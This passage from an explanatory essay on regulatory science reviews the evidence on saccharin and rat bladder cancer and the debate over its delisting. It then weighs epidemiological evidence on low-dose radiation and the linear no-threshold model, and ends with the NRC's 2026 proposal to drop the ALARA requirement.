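Krowech and colleagues, reviewing the evidence three years after IARC, were less convinced. They called the precipitate the leading hypothesis but concluded that nobody had adequately shown it to be how saccharin causes tumours in rats. Several findings didn't fit well:

- Most of the research on urine used a strain called Fischer 344, whereas the main cancer studies used Sprague-Dawley rats. When adult Sprague-Dawley rats ate 5% saccharin for a year, their bladders looked normal even under an electron microscope.
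- Nobody had shown that the precipitate forms in newborn rats, although the weeks after birth are when saccharin matters most.
- Female rats lack the urinary protein that supposedly explains why males are more sensitive, but their bladder cells still multiplied, though less than the males' did.
- In one study of a third strain, the bladder lining grew abnormally even though the urine was acidic, and 3 of 70 males developed bladder tumours.

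The only two-generation study of another sodium salt also fits the theory poorly. Rats fed a diet containing 7% sodium ascorbate got about as much sodium as they would have from a similar amount of sodium saccharin, yet only 2 of 52 developed bladder cancer. Precancerous growths were more common than in the control group (9 of 52 against 1 of 58), so the salt had some effect. The comparison with saccharin is loose because this study used Fischer rats, but it leaves open the possibility that saccharin has an effect of its own.

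Krowech and colleagues list some other possible mechanisms. A change in how bladder cells exchange sodium and acid could make them divide more often. Saccharin might also affect the receptors through which a growth factor in urine stimulates cells. Scientists had suggested that those receptors play a role in human bladder cancer, so this mechanism might not be limited to rats. But hardly anyone had studied these possibilities, and they remained speculative. The gaps in the evidence make it doubtful that the precipitate is the whole explanation, but they don't invalidate the experiments in which changing the urine changed the cancer rate.

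### What the human studies could detect

More than 20 case-control studies have asked people with bladder cancer, and similar people without it, about their past use of sweeteners. One of them, *Artificial Sweeteners and Human Bladder Cancer* by Howe, Burch and colleagues, appeared in September 1977, when Congress was still debating the ban. It covered 480 men and 152 women with the disease in three Canadian provinces, each matched to a neighbour of the same sex and similar age. Sweetener use was more common among the male patients (73 against 47), which implies a risk 1.6 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.4. Among women, sweetener use was associated with a lower risk of the disease, with a relative risk of 0.6.

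The US National Cancer Institute then ran a far larger study. Hoover and Strasser (1980), in *Artificial sweeteners and human bladder cancer*, compared 3,010 bladder cancer patients from ten areas of the United States with 5,783 controls. The same share of male patients and male controls, just over 40%, had used artificial sweeteners. The relative risk for people who had ever used them was 0.99 in men (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.10) and 1.07 in women (0.89 to 1.29).

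The dispute is about two subgroups that Hoover and Strasser had decided in advance to examine. If saccharin is a weak carcinogen, its effect should be easiest to see in people with little other risk, so they looked at white women who had never smoked or worked with bladder carcinogens. Those who had used table-top sweeteners at least twice a day for ten years or more had 2.7 times the usual risk. If saccharin instead makes other carcinogens more potent, the effect should appear in heavy smokers, and among men who smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day, sweetener users had a higher risk. Hoover and Strasser concluded that these results did not establish a causal link but suggested that artificial sweeteners are weakly carcinogenic.

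Choosing subgroups beforehand is much better than searching the data for them afterwards, but the figure of 2.7 comes from only 16 patients and 18 controls. IARC also notes that among non-smoking men, who should have been another sensitive group, the risk fell as daily use rose. Publicity about the proposed ban may also have affected people's memories, since a patient who has heard that saccharin causes bladder cancer may try harder to recall using it. Chance and faulty memory seem the most likely explanations, though a small effect in very heavy users is harder to dismiss. Krowech and colleagues reanalysed the published figures and found no increase in risk below about ten servings a day, but a rising trend from there to 18. In 1994 National Cancer Institute researchers reported a 30% higher risk in people who consumed more than 1.6 grams of sweetener a day.

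The combined studies don't show an overall effect. *A review of epidemiological studies on artificial sweeteners and bladder cancer* (1985) pooled case-control studies with more than 5,000 patients and found a relative risk just under 0.98. It also covered 27,000 diabetics, who presumably use a lot of sweetener. They had 30% fewer deaths from bladder cancer than expected, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, partly because diabetics may smoke less than other people.

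All these studies would probably have missed an effect as small as the one the rat data implied. Hertz-Picciotto and Neutra calculated in 1994 that, if people are as sensitive as rats, drinking more than a dozen diet drinks a day would raise the risk of bladder cancer by only about 10%. So the human studies can't show whether people are less sensitive than rats, though they do make it unlikely that people are much more sensitive. The calculation also casts doubt on the subgroup findings, because a risk 2.7 times as high in women who used sweetener a few times a day is far more than the rat data would predict.

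The biggest gap in the human evidence is exposure in early childhood. Rats developed many tumours only if they were exposed to saccharin soon after birth, but almost nobody has studied people exposed that early. The exception is a study of Danes born during the Second World War, when sugar was scarce and saccharin use rose four- or fivefold. They had no more bladder cancer than people born a decade earlier, but the researchers followed them only to the age of 34, probably too early for most such cancers to appear.

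### How the restrictions came off

The FDA formally withdrew its proposal to ban saccharin in 1991. The first relaxation of the warning rules came in 1996, when Congress abolished the notices that shops had to display but kept the warning on packages. Products still carried that warning in May 2000, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time.

Also in 1996, the National Toxicology Program revised its criteria for listing carcinogens. Reviewers could now consider strong evidence that a substance causes cancer in animals by a mechanism that does not operate in people. A new procedure also let outsiders request a substance's removal from the list, and the Calorie Control Council requested saccharin's. Two panels of government scientists supported the request, by 7 votes to 3 and 6 to 2. Then, in October 1997, an outside advisory board voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the list, as Oncology NEWS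 International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an 'Anticipated' Carcinogen* reported. Across all three panels, 16 members favoured removal and 9 opposed it.

In 1999, IARC moved saccharin from "possibly carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable", but continued to find "sufficient evidence" that sodium saccharin causes cancer in animals. Read literally, the Delaney clause would therefore still have forbidden saccharin.

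In May 2000, after inviting further comment, the National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list. It admitted that nobody could be absolutely certain saccharin is harmless, and that the human studies could neither prove nor disprove a weak effect. Congress abolished the warning label that December. The label's statement about laboratory animals was still true, but it no longer seemed a good reason to warn people.

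Two later relaxations added little new evidence. California removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens in April 2001. OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001) explains that state law had required the listing only while IARC or the National Toxicology Program called saccharin a carcinogen. The delisting covered only the acid form. The state's own experts had separately listed sodium saccharin, the form that gives rats tumours, and it was still on the list in October 2002. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped treating saccharin as hazardous waste in December 2010, seven years after an industry petition. The petitioners had argued that the health agencies the EPA originally relied on had changed their minds. Hensley, in *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage*, reports that nobody objected during the public comment period. Several of the official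 decisions in saccharin's favour rest on the same two reviews.

### The objections to delisting

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, opposed the federal delisting on several grounds. CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* names Emmanuel Farber, who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on saccharin in 1978, among the scientists who agreed with CSPI.

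The most serious objection is that saccharin caused tumours in other organs of animals, including the lungs, ovaries and uterus. A precipitate in urine can't explain a tumour in the lung, so if saccharin did cause these tumours, the mechanism would not rule out a risk to people. IARC answers that the bladder is the only organ affected. The evidence for other sites is weak. In the Wisconsin study, which had 20 females in each group, uterine cancers occurred in none of the controls and in one, two and two animals at rising doses. One mouse study found thyroid tumours, but the National Toxicology Program thought that the positive mouse results needed confirmation. However, the large 1985 study helps less here than its size suggests, because the researchers examined organs outside the urinary system under a microscope only if they could already see something wrong.

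CSPI also pointed out that saccharin makes other carcinogens more potent. Cohen and colleagues showed this in rats, but they also found that the effect disappears in acidic urine, so the same mechanism may well account for it. This answer depends on the explanation of that mechanism being right. The best direct evidence in people comes from the National Cancer Institute's subgroup of heavy smokers, which is too small to settle the matter.

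CSPI called the institute's study the best human study and said it had linked bladder cancer to sweeteners. That overstates the result, since the study found no link among users as a whole. CSPI had a better case when it criticised Kenneth Olden, the federal institute director, for citing decades of further human experience. National cancer rates are unlikely to reveal a small effect, because few people consume large amounts of saccharin and smoking habits changed over the same decades. The delisting depended mainly on evidence about the biological mechanism.

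Finally, CSPI feared a precedent for other chemicals that cause cancer in animals but haven't been proved to do so in people. The same federal report also removed ethyl acrylate, a substance used to make paint. It had caused stomach tumours only when researchers delivered concentrated doses straight into the stomachs of rats and mice, injuring the tissue. Trade groups had requested both removals. An industry has a strong incentive to pay for research that might clear its product, and nobody has a similar incentive to look for a second mechanism, so such research needs careful checking, though this isn't a reason to ignore it.

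### What a mechanism can rule out

Loosening a limit is justified if a single mechanism explains all the harm in animals and cannot operate in people at realistic doses. For saccharin, the evidence that the precipitate that injures rats' bladders is harmless to people is strong, because it rests on dose as well as on differences in urine. The lowest dose at which researchers saw extra cell division in rats was 0.5% of the diet, or about 200 milligrams per kilogram a day, which is at least 200 times what people consume on average. If tumours require repeated injury, a dose too small to injure the bladder should not cause them, even in someone whose urine resembled a rat's.

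Neither protection would apply if saccharin also damaged DNA directly. Such damage could happen in any species, and there might be no safe dose. Most tests for it were negative. But in 2002 Sasaki and colleagues found DNA damage in the stomachs and colons of mice that had swallowed 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, though none in their bladders. Very high concentrations also caused mutations in one line of human cells. IARC thinks the high salt concentration in the test dishes explains some, but not all, of the positive results in cells.

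Experiments that block the known mechanism can show whether saccharin also causes cancer in another way. When Cohen and colleagues blocked it by making the rats' urine acidic, 28% of those on sodium saccharin developed cancer, compared with 31% of those on ordinary food, so there seems to be no other mechanism. But with only about 40 rats in each group, the margin of error on that difference is around 20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a second mechanism that gave cancer to another tenth of the rats. The rats on calcium saccharin, which supplied no extra sodium, had a cancer rate of 53%, which may hint at such a mechanism.

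A second mechanism that causes few of the tumours at high doses could cause most of them at low doses. If it caused a tenth of the tumours at the 7.5% dose, also worked in people, and had an effect proportional to dose, it would cause tumours in about 3% of rats at 3,000 milligrams per kilogram a day and in about 1 person in 100,000 at 1 milligram per kilogram. The precipitate would cause none at that lower dose, so the second mechanism would account for the entire human risk. No realistic study of rats or people could detect it. More research on the precipitate wouldn't settle whether such a small and speculative risk justifies a warning label, because that depends on costs and values.

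Even when a substance proves safer than feared, its impurities may still be a hazard. In *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts* (2024), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) raised the acceptable daily intake of saccharin from 3.8 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The old limit was based on the rat tumours, which EFSA now considers specific to male rats, and the new one is based on weight loss in animals. But EFSA was concerned that impurities from the Maumee process, one of the two main manufacturing methods, might damage DNA. The higher limit therefore depends on restricting production to the other method, according to DHI's *New and higher ADI for saccharin*. In 1999 the only US producer was using the Maumee process.

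## Studies of exposed people: cancer at low radiation doses

Scientists agree that radiation causes cancer in people, so it can't be cleared the way saccharin was. They disagree about how much risk, if any, small doses carry. US regulators have long assumed that every dose adds some risk. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, to reconsider that assumption.

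### Doses, and two kinds of harm

The gray (Gy) measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, and the sievert (Sv) adjusts it for how damaging that kind of radiation is. For gamma rays and X-rays, the main kinds in the studies below, 1 gray counts as 1 sievert. Most doses are small enough to give in thousandths, as milligrays (mGy) or millisieverts (mSv). US regulations use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv, so 100 millirem equals 1 mSv.

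Everyone receives some radiation. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, puts the average American's dose at 6.2 mSv a year. About half of it comes from natural sources such as radon gas, and most of the rest from medical scans. Some other doses help with scale:

| Exposure | Dose |
|---|---|
| Flight across the United States | 0.035 mSv |
| US limit for members of the public, per year | 1 mSv |
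| Natural background in the United States, per year | about 3 mSv |
| One CT scan of a child's head (dose to bone marrow) | about 14 mGy |
| US limit for radiation workers, per year | 50 mSv |
| Usual upper end of what researchers call a "low dose" | 100 mSv |

The two legal limits cover only radiation from the regulated activity, on top of what people get from nature and medicine.

Very high doses of radiation can kill enough cells to burn the skin or make the bone marrow fail. A small dose kills too few cells to matter, so this kind of damage has a threshold, and regulators can set a limit safely below it. Cancer, however, can begin with a single damaged cell. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Specialists call such chance effects "stochastic", and it is hard to say whether they have a threshold.

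### The straight line and its rivals

Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. A common estimate is that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, so 100 mSv adds 0.5 points and 10 mSv adds 0.05. About 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway. Someone who received the public limit of 1 mSv every year for 70 years would accumulate 70 mSv, which would raise the 20% to 20.35%. Pappas reports the same figure from the NRC.

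LNT has four main rivals:

- **A threshold.** Doses below a certain level cause no cancer, and risk rises only above it.
- **A linear-quadratic curve.** The extra risk is aD + bD², where D is the dose. Suppose that a and b are both 2.5%, with D in sieverts. A dose of 1 Sv then adds 5%, as under LNT, but 100 mSv adds only 0.275% instead of 0.5%.
- **A reduced slope.** Risk is proportional to dose, but the line is less steep when the dose is small or arrives slowly. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, divides the slope from high doses by 2. The 5% figure already includes this reduction.
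- **Hormesis.** Small doses stimulate the body's defences and make cancer less likely.

Small doses would be harmless only if there were a threshold or hormesis. Under the other two models, they would do harm, but less than a straight line drawn from high doses would suggest, perhaps half as much. The line could also underestimate the harm, if each millisievert does more damage at low doses than at high ones.

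### How many people a study needs

The simplest study would compare people who received a certain dose with similar people who didn't, and count cancer deaths. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual risk of dying of cancer, here 20%, and d is the extra risk from the dose. The 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% in a test that looks only for harm, and the 0.842 to a statistical power of 80%. With an extra risk of 5% per sievert, the results are:

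| Dose | Risk of dying of cancer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 20.5% | 79,000 |
| 50 mSv | 20.25% | 320,000 |
| 10 mSv | 20.05% | 7.9 million |
| 1 mSv | 20.005% | 790 million |

Halving the dose quadruples the number of people a study needs, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the extra risk. For a dose of 1 mSv, each group would need more than twice as many people as live in the United States, and researchers would have to follow everyone until death.

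A study with 10,000 people in each group would have only a 22% chance of detecting the effect of 100 mSv. If it found no effect, the odds that the dose is harmless would rise by a factor of only about 1.2.

Studying more people also doesn't remove bias. If smoking doubles a person's risk of fatal cancer and a fifth of people smoke, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of smokers between the two groups is enough to imitate or hide the effect of 10 mSv.

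Researchers usually include people with a wide range of doses and estimate how steeply cancer rates rise with dose. This slope is much easier to measure than the effect of small doses alone, but most of the information comes from the people with the highest doses. To apply the slope to small doses, researchers have to assume that the line stays straight, which is the point in dispute.

### The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

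The 5% figure comes mainly from the Life Span Study, which follows 120,321 people, most of them survivors of the atomic bombs. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from their distance from the explosion, their surroundings and their posture at the time. In *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*, a review from the foundation that runs the study, Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman (2025) report that the study has lost track of only 0.07% of participants. About 80% of participants received less than 100 mGy, and 2% received 1 Gy or more.

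For someone who was 30 at the time of the bombing, a dose of 1 Gy raises the rate of death from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) at age 70 by 42%. A straight line fits the full range of doses well, but the curve bends upward among survivors who received less than 2 Gy, and the latest analyses suggest a similar bend more generally. This supports critics of LNT, because a straight line fitted to such a curve overestimates the risk at low doses. Kamiya and colleagues say the reason for the bend is unclear but may be differences between types of cancer. Leukaemia follows a linear-quadratic curve, and one common skin cancer seems to have a threshold of 0.63 Gy.

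The lowest dose at which an increase in cancer is detectable depends on the analysis. According to *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden*, an early analysis found a significant increase in solid cancers below 100 mSv. A later analysis, which looked at men and women separately, found a significant increase in women only from 125 mGy upward and none in men below 300 mGy. Splitting the data by sex makes any increase harder to detect.

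The survivors received their dose within seconds, whereas workers receive theirs over decades. The study began in 1950, so it leaves out everyone who died in the first five years, and those who survived may have been unusually robust. The dose estimates also exclude fallout and other radiation left behind by the bombs. Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*, inferred from cancer deaths that some men west of the Hiroshima explosion received more than 2 Sv from these sources. *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, a critical commentary from 2026, reports that established estimates are only 20 to 30 mGy. Inferring a dose from the cancers it is supposed to explain is risky, and other evidence points to low doses. For example, a relief unit that worked in Hiroshima in the week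 after the bombing received an estimated 13 mSv on average. But nobody has fully explained why cancer deaths were so unevenly distributed around the explosion.

### Workers who receive their dose slowly

INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, comes closer to the exposures that regulators deal with. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) covers 309,932 workers who wore radiation badges, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers by the end of the study. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). The average dose among exposed workers was 21 mGy, which corresponds to a death rate about 1% higher.

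The researchers also repeated the analysis using only low cumulative doses. The last column below shows how much more probable each result is if risk rises by 42% per gray, the rate found in the survivors, than if these doses are harmless. The calculation is approximate and allows for chance but not for bias.

| Cumulative doses included | Rise in death rate per gray (90% interval) | Factor in favour of a risk |
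|---|---|---|
| 0–200 mGy | 97% (55% to 139%) | about 130 |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% (45% to 180%) | about 10 |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% (20% to 260%) | 2.5 |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% (−133% to 406%) | 1.2 |

The factors can't be combined, because each row includes the data from the rows below it. The evidence for a risk is fairly strong up to 100 mGy and modest up to 50 mGy. Below 20 mGy, even a study of 300,000 people provides almost no evidence for or against a risk. The slope also gets steeper at lower doses, whereas in the survivors' data it gets shallower.

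INWORKS has no records of who smoked, but the slope for solid cancers other than lung cancer was 46% per gray, nearly as steep as for all solid cancers. If the workers with high doses had smoked more, one would expect lung cancer to account for much of the rise. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease caused mostly by smoking, rose by only 12% per gray, though the margin of error is wide (−43% to 68%). When lung cancer and pleural cancer, the cancers most associated with asbestos, were both left out, the slope for the remaining solid cancers was 43% per gray.

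More strangely, the slope depends on when people were hired. It was 20% per gray among those hired before 1958, with an interval that included zero, and 144% among those hired from 1965 onwards. The epidemiologist Richard Wakeford complained in 2025 that such differences make the results "disappointingly difficult" to interpret. In *Worker studies and their interpretation*, Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025) argue against the obvious explanation, that early badges were inaccurate, because bad dose records should have distorted the leukaemia results too, and those hardly vary with hiring date.

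They find smoking a more promising explanation. The early workers belonged to a generation of heavy smokers and had more cancer to begin with. If radiation adds the same number of deaths whether or not people smoke, those deaths would be a smaller percentage increase among the early workers. This could well explain part of the difference. To explain all of it, the early workers' ordinary cancer rate would have to be about seven times the later workers', which is implausible, although the margins of error allow for a much smaller gap. Until someone explains the rest, the exact slope from INWORKS deserves less confidence than its narrow interval suggests.

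The Million Person Study, a newer American project, combines more than 30 groups of workers and veterans, according to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which works on it. One of its latest papers, *Mortality among U.S. Industrial Radiographers Exposed to Ionizing Radiation, 1969-2019* (2026), covers 123,401 people who inspected metal parts with gamma rays. Their death rate from solid cancers rose by 6% per 100 mGy, or 60% per gray, close to the INWORKS figure. But their death rate from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease rose faster, by 19% per 100 mGy, which suggests that the radiographers with high doses also smoked more. Many had also worked with asbestos. Excluding lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, the rise in solid cancer deaths was 2% per 100 mGy, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%. That is compatible with no effect and also with the 4.3%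 that INWORKS found after a similar exclusion.

Leukaemia is more informative here because smoking affects it much less than it affects lung cancer. It rose by 45% per 100 mGy (5% to 85%), which the researchers call convincing evidence of a risk at cumulative doses up to 200 mGy. Unlike in INWORKS, the increase in solid cancers per unit of dose was about the same in early and later workers.

### Children's CT scans

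Children are more sensitive to radiation than adults, and childhood leukaemia is rare enough that a small number of extra cases is detectable. In *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* (2025), Smith-Bindman and colleagues followed 3.7 million children in the United States and Canada. They estimated each child's bone marrow dose from medical scans and recorded 2,961 blood cancers. The risk was 1.41 times that of unexposed children at 1 to 5 mGy, 1.82 times at 15 to 20 mGy and 3.59 times at 50 to 100 mGy. Among children who received at least 30 mGy, the researchers attributed about 26 extra cancers per 10,000 to the exposure.

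These are large effects at doses where critics of LNT say nobody has found any. But on a mailing list for medical physicists, in *Heads up on NEJM paper on radiation exposure in peds* (2025), one physicist objected that children who need several CT scans tend to have serious illnesses that themselves raise the risk of blood cancer. Another member summarised the researchers' answer, which was that they had recorded why the children were scanned, and symptoms of these cancers were not common reasons. This is a good answer to the worry that undiagnosed cancers led to the scans, but it does less to rule out other illnesses that predispose a child to cancer.

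The study's figures show signs of some bias. The overall trend is an increase of 254% per 100 mGy, or about 8% at 3 mGy, but the children who received 1 to 5 mGy had an increase of 41%. A likely reason is that children who get scans are less healthy than those who get none. The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed as little as six months after exposure, whereas extra leukaemia deaths among the bomb survivors appeared only after about two years.

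Still, bias of this kind doesn't easily explain why risk rises from 1.41 to 3.59 among the children who had scans. For it to do so, sicker children would have to receive more radiation and also be several times as prone to blood cancer. The pattern also appears outside North America. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports an international finding that children with two or three CT scans had a 50% higher risk than those with one. Almatova, Absattarova and colleagues (2026), in *Radiation safety and cancer risks in pediatric computed tomography*, identified seven large studies of childhood CT, with more than 11 million people in total. The evidence that doses below 100 mGy pose a risk to children is therefore substantial, although the true risk is probably smaller than the North American study suggests.

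### Studies of whole districts

Studies that compare cancer rates between places usually involve doses too small for an effect to be detected, even when they cover millions of people. *External ambient radiation exposure and cancer mortality trends around Qinshan*, published in 2026, found no effect near a Chinese nuclear plant where people received at most 0.09 mSv a year, or 2.7 mSv over 30 years. By the formula above, a study would need more than 100 million people in each group to detect the effect that LNT predicts at that total dose.

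Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Proximity to nuclear power plants associated with increased cancer mortality* (2026) describes higher cancer death rates in US counties closer to nuclear plants. The researchers stress that this doesn't establish a cause. By the same arithmetic, if doses near the plants are as low as operators report, radiation should not produce a visible difference between counties even if LNT is correct, so other differences between the counties are a more likely explanation.

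People in some places receive larger doses from natural radiation. Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, cite Kerala in India and Ramsar in Iran, where studies have found no conclusive evidence of extra cancer. Some studies elsewhere find less cancer where background radiation is high. But *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* notes that such places are often high in the mountains, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, whose inhabitants had unusually low rates of fatal cancer. Researchers later compared residents whose homes had high radon levels with those whose homes had low levels, and found no difference.

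### What DNA repair implies

Cells repair most damage to their DNA, and badly damaged cells often kill themselves before they can become cancerous. In some experiments, a small dose of radiation also helps cells withstand a larger one, which biologists call an adaptive response. Wagner and colleagues argue that these defences may reduce or eliminate the harm when a dose builds up slowly.

Repair of radiation damage produces a threshold, a dose below which radiation adds no cancer risk, only if the repair becomes perfect at low doses. If cells repair 99% of the damage at every dose, risk rises a hundred times less steeply than it would without repair, but still in a straight line from zero. The slopes measured in human studies already include the effect of repair, because the survivors and the workers had working repair systems too.

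There is a physical reason to doubt that radiation has a threshold dose below which it causes no cancer. Radiation passes through tissue as separate tracks. At a dose of around 1 mGy or less, most cell nuclei are crossed by one track or none. Halving such a dose halves the number of cells hit, but each of those cells suffers the same damage. If one track can sometimes cause a mutation that the cell fails to repair, the number of these mutations should be proportional to the dose. NRC staff used this argument in 2012, when they judged a threshold unlikely. They added that there is no reason to expect the body's later defences to act differently against a tumour caused by radiation than against any other tumour.

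The argument assumes that cells respond independently and that their defences work equally well at every dose. Adaptive responses are evidence against this, since irradiating some cells may strengthen the defences of others. But irradiated cells can also harm their neighbours, which could make small doses more harmful than a straight line suggests. The biology therefore makes several dose-response curves plausible at low doses but doesn't establish any of them. For saccharin, by contrast, researchers blocked the suspected mechanism in rats, and the extra cancers disappeared.

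### The case against LNT, and the replies

Wagner and colleagues wrote their review for the Department of Energy's nuclear energy office. They concede that the science is unsettled but think most of the evidence shows that current standards are too cautious. They would keep the workers' limit of 50 mSv a year, end the requirement to reduce doses below it, and raise the public limit from 1 to 5 mSv a year.

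They mainly argue that decades of research have not shown significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. They quote the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation safety specialists, which holds that effects below about 100 mSv above background are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many individual studies found no significant effect at these doses, but most were too small to detect the effect that LNT predicts. INWORKS did find a significant rise when it included only doses up to 100 mGy, and even when it included only those up to 50 mGy.

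The argument's evidence also doesn't fully support its recommendation. The Health Physics Society's 100 mSv refers to radiation from all sources combined, whereas the workers' limit starts again each year. Someone who received the maximum every year would pass 100 mSv after two years and reach 2 Sv after 40. At 5% per sievert, that would add 10 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. Few workers come near this dose, but studies that find no added cancer below 100 mSv can't show that such a career would be safe. That would require evidence that the body recovers fully from each year's dose.

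The critics' second argument is that a dose spread over decades does less harm than the same dose received in seconds. This is plausible, and the ICRP allows for it by dividing its risk estimate by 2. The best evidence for it comes from workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, whose cancer slope was a third to a quarter as steep as that in INWORKS, although their dose records are poor. But if slow exposure were much safer, the slope in INWORKS should have been clearly lower than in comparable male bomb survivors. It was higher, at 52% per gray compared with 32% per sievert, though chance could explain the difference.

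Critics also object that LNT is an extrapolation treated as fact. Augustine (2025), in *A better model?*, points out that the line from the bomb survivors is based on relatively large doses, above 0.2 Gy. Defenders largely agree. The ICRP says that studies of people give LNT "considerable, although not decisive, support", and that they generally can't show whether a few tens of millisieverts cause cancer. The National Academies' *Scientific Basis for Radiation Protection* (2022) also describes radiation protection at low doses as based on assumptions, because clear evidence is lacking. Defenders argue that someone has to choose an assumption, and that a straight line is simple and fits the data that exist. Breakthrough Journal's *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure* observes that regulators make similar assumptions about other hazards.

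That is a good reason to keep using LNT to set limits, but not to treat its predictions as counts of real victims. Multiplying a tiny dose by a large population can produce a prediction of hundreds of deaths even though the true number could be zero.

### What the NRC concluded

The executive order said that LNT lacks a sound scientific basis (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The NRC responded in July 2026 with the proposed rule *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, which would drop the ALARA duty but keep the science behind it. The agency found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" to LNT and not enough evidence to refute it. It accepted much of what critics say about DNA repair and adaptive responses, and acknowledged that the margin of error at very low doses includes zero risk, but still called a linear model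 the most appropriate basis for radiation protection.

The order had also directed the NRC to consider fixed limits below which no further precautions would be necessary. Such a limit makes sense if there is a threshold, and the NRC concluded that the evidence doesn't support one for cancer. It cited a 2020 review which found that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv), a fifth of what a worker may legally receive in a year. The agency also noted that cataracts, long thought to have a threshold, may have a lower one than scientists believed, or none.

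These conclusions are somewhat more credible because the president who issued the order wanted a different answer. The 1 rem (10 mSv) figure is less certain than the rest, since INWORKS provides almost no information below 20 mGy and any such estimate depends heavily on how researchers combine imperfect studies. A threshold at that level would make small doses harmless only if it applied to each dose separately or to the dose received within a limited period. If it applied to a person's lifetime total, natural radiation would take everyone past 10 mSv by about the age of four, and every later dose would add risk, as under LNT.

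More research could narrow the uncertainty. In 2022 the National Academies estimated that a proper research programme would cost $100 million a year for 15 years, according to an opinion article in Scientific American. Such a programme could plausibly establish how large the risk is between 20 and 100 mSv, but no feasible study of cancer rates could do so for a dose of 1 mSv.

Nobody has shown that radiation is less dangerous than regulators assumed. For cumulative doses of 50 to 100 mSv, the newer studies of workers and children suggest that the risk is real and at least as large as the usual estimate. For doses of a few millisieverts, the risk may be zero, but the evidence for that is no better than when the limits were set. The better argument for relaxing rules on such doses is that the risk would be small even if the linear no-threshold (LNT) model were exactly right. At a risk of 5%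 per sievert, sparing 20,000 people 1 mSv each would prevent about one fatal cancer, and a regulator can reasonably ask how much that is worth.

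## Experience with a rule as a reason to relax it: the US proposal to drop ALARA

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already values avoiding small doses of radiation at $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is a dose of 1 rem (10 mSv) to one person, or any set of doses that adds up to the same total, such as 1 mSv to each of ten people. At that rate, sparing 20,000 people 1 mSv each, which would prevent about one fatal cancer, is worth $10.4 million.

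A price like this can help an employer decide when it has done enough to reduce doses that are already within legal limits. US employers have to make that decision because they have a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA while keeping LNT. It argued mainly that decades of experience had shown ALARA to be vague and needlessly expensive.

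### How ALARA works below a dose limit

Under ALARA, an employer whose workers receive 40 mSv a year breaks the rules if it could easily have kept their doses to 10, even though the legal limit is 50. Employers lower doses by rehearsing jobs so they take less time, using remote-controlled tools, putting lead between workers and a radioactive pipe, or waiting for short-lived isotopes to decay.

In 1959 the ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", and it later settled on "as low as reasonably achievable". The idea follows from LNT, because if every dose adds some risk, reducing even a very low dose has some health benefit. The sensible place to stop is where the next reduction would cost more than it is worth.

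People often overlook the word "reasonably" in ALARA, which stands for "as low as reasonably achievable". The introduction to Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a standard designed to keep exposure "as low as possible", which, taken literally, would mean closing every nuclear plant.

Suppose ten workers must each spend 20 hours repairing a valve beside a pipe that gives them 0.1 mSv an hour. Their manager is considering a temporary lead shield that would halve the dose rate.

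1. Without the shield, each worker receives 2 mSv. The ten together receive 20 mSv, or 2 person-rem.
2. The shield would save half of that, or 1 person-rem.
3. Two other workers would have to spend five hours each beside the bare pipe to install it, receiving 0.1 person-rem between them. The net saving is 0.9 person-rem.
4. At $5,200 per person-rem, the shield is worth $4,680.

The manager should install the shield if it costs $3,000, but can reasonably leave it out and let the workers receive the dose if it costs $8,000. If the valve needs the same repair every year and the shield can stay in place for ten years, however, the shield saves 9.9 person-rem, valued at about $51,000 before discounting, and is well worth installing even at $8,000.

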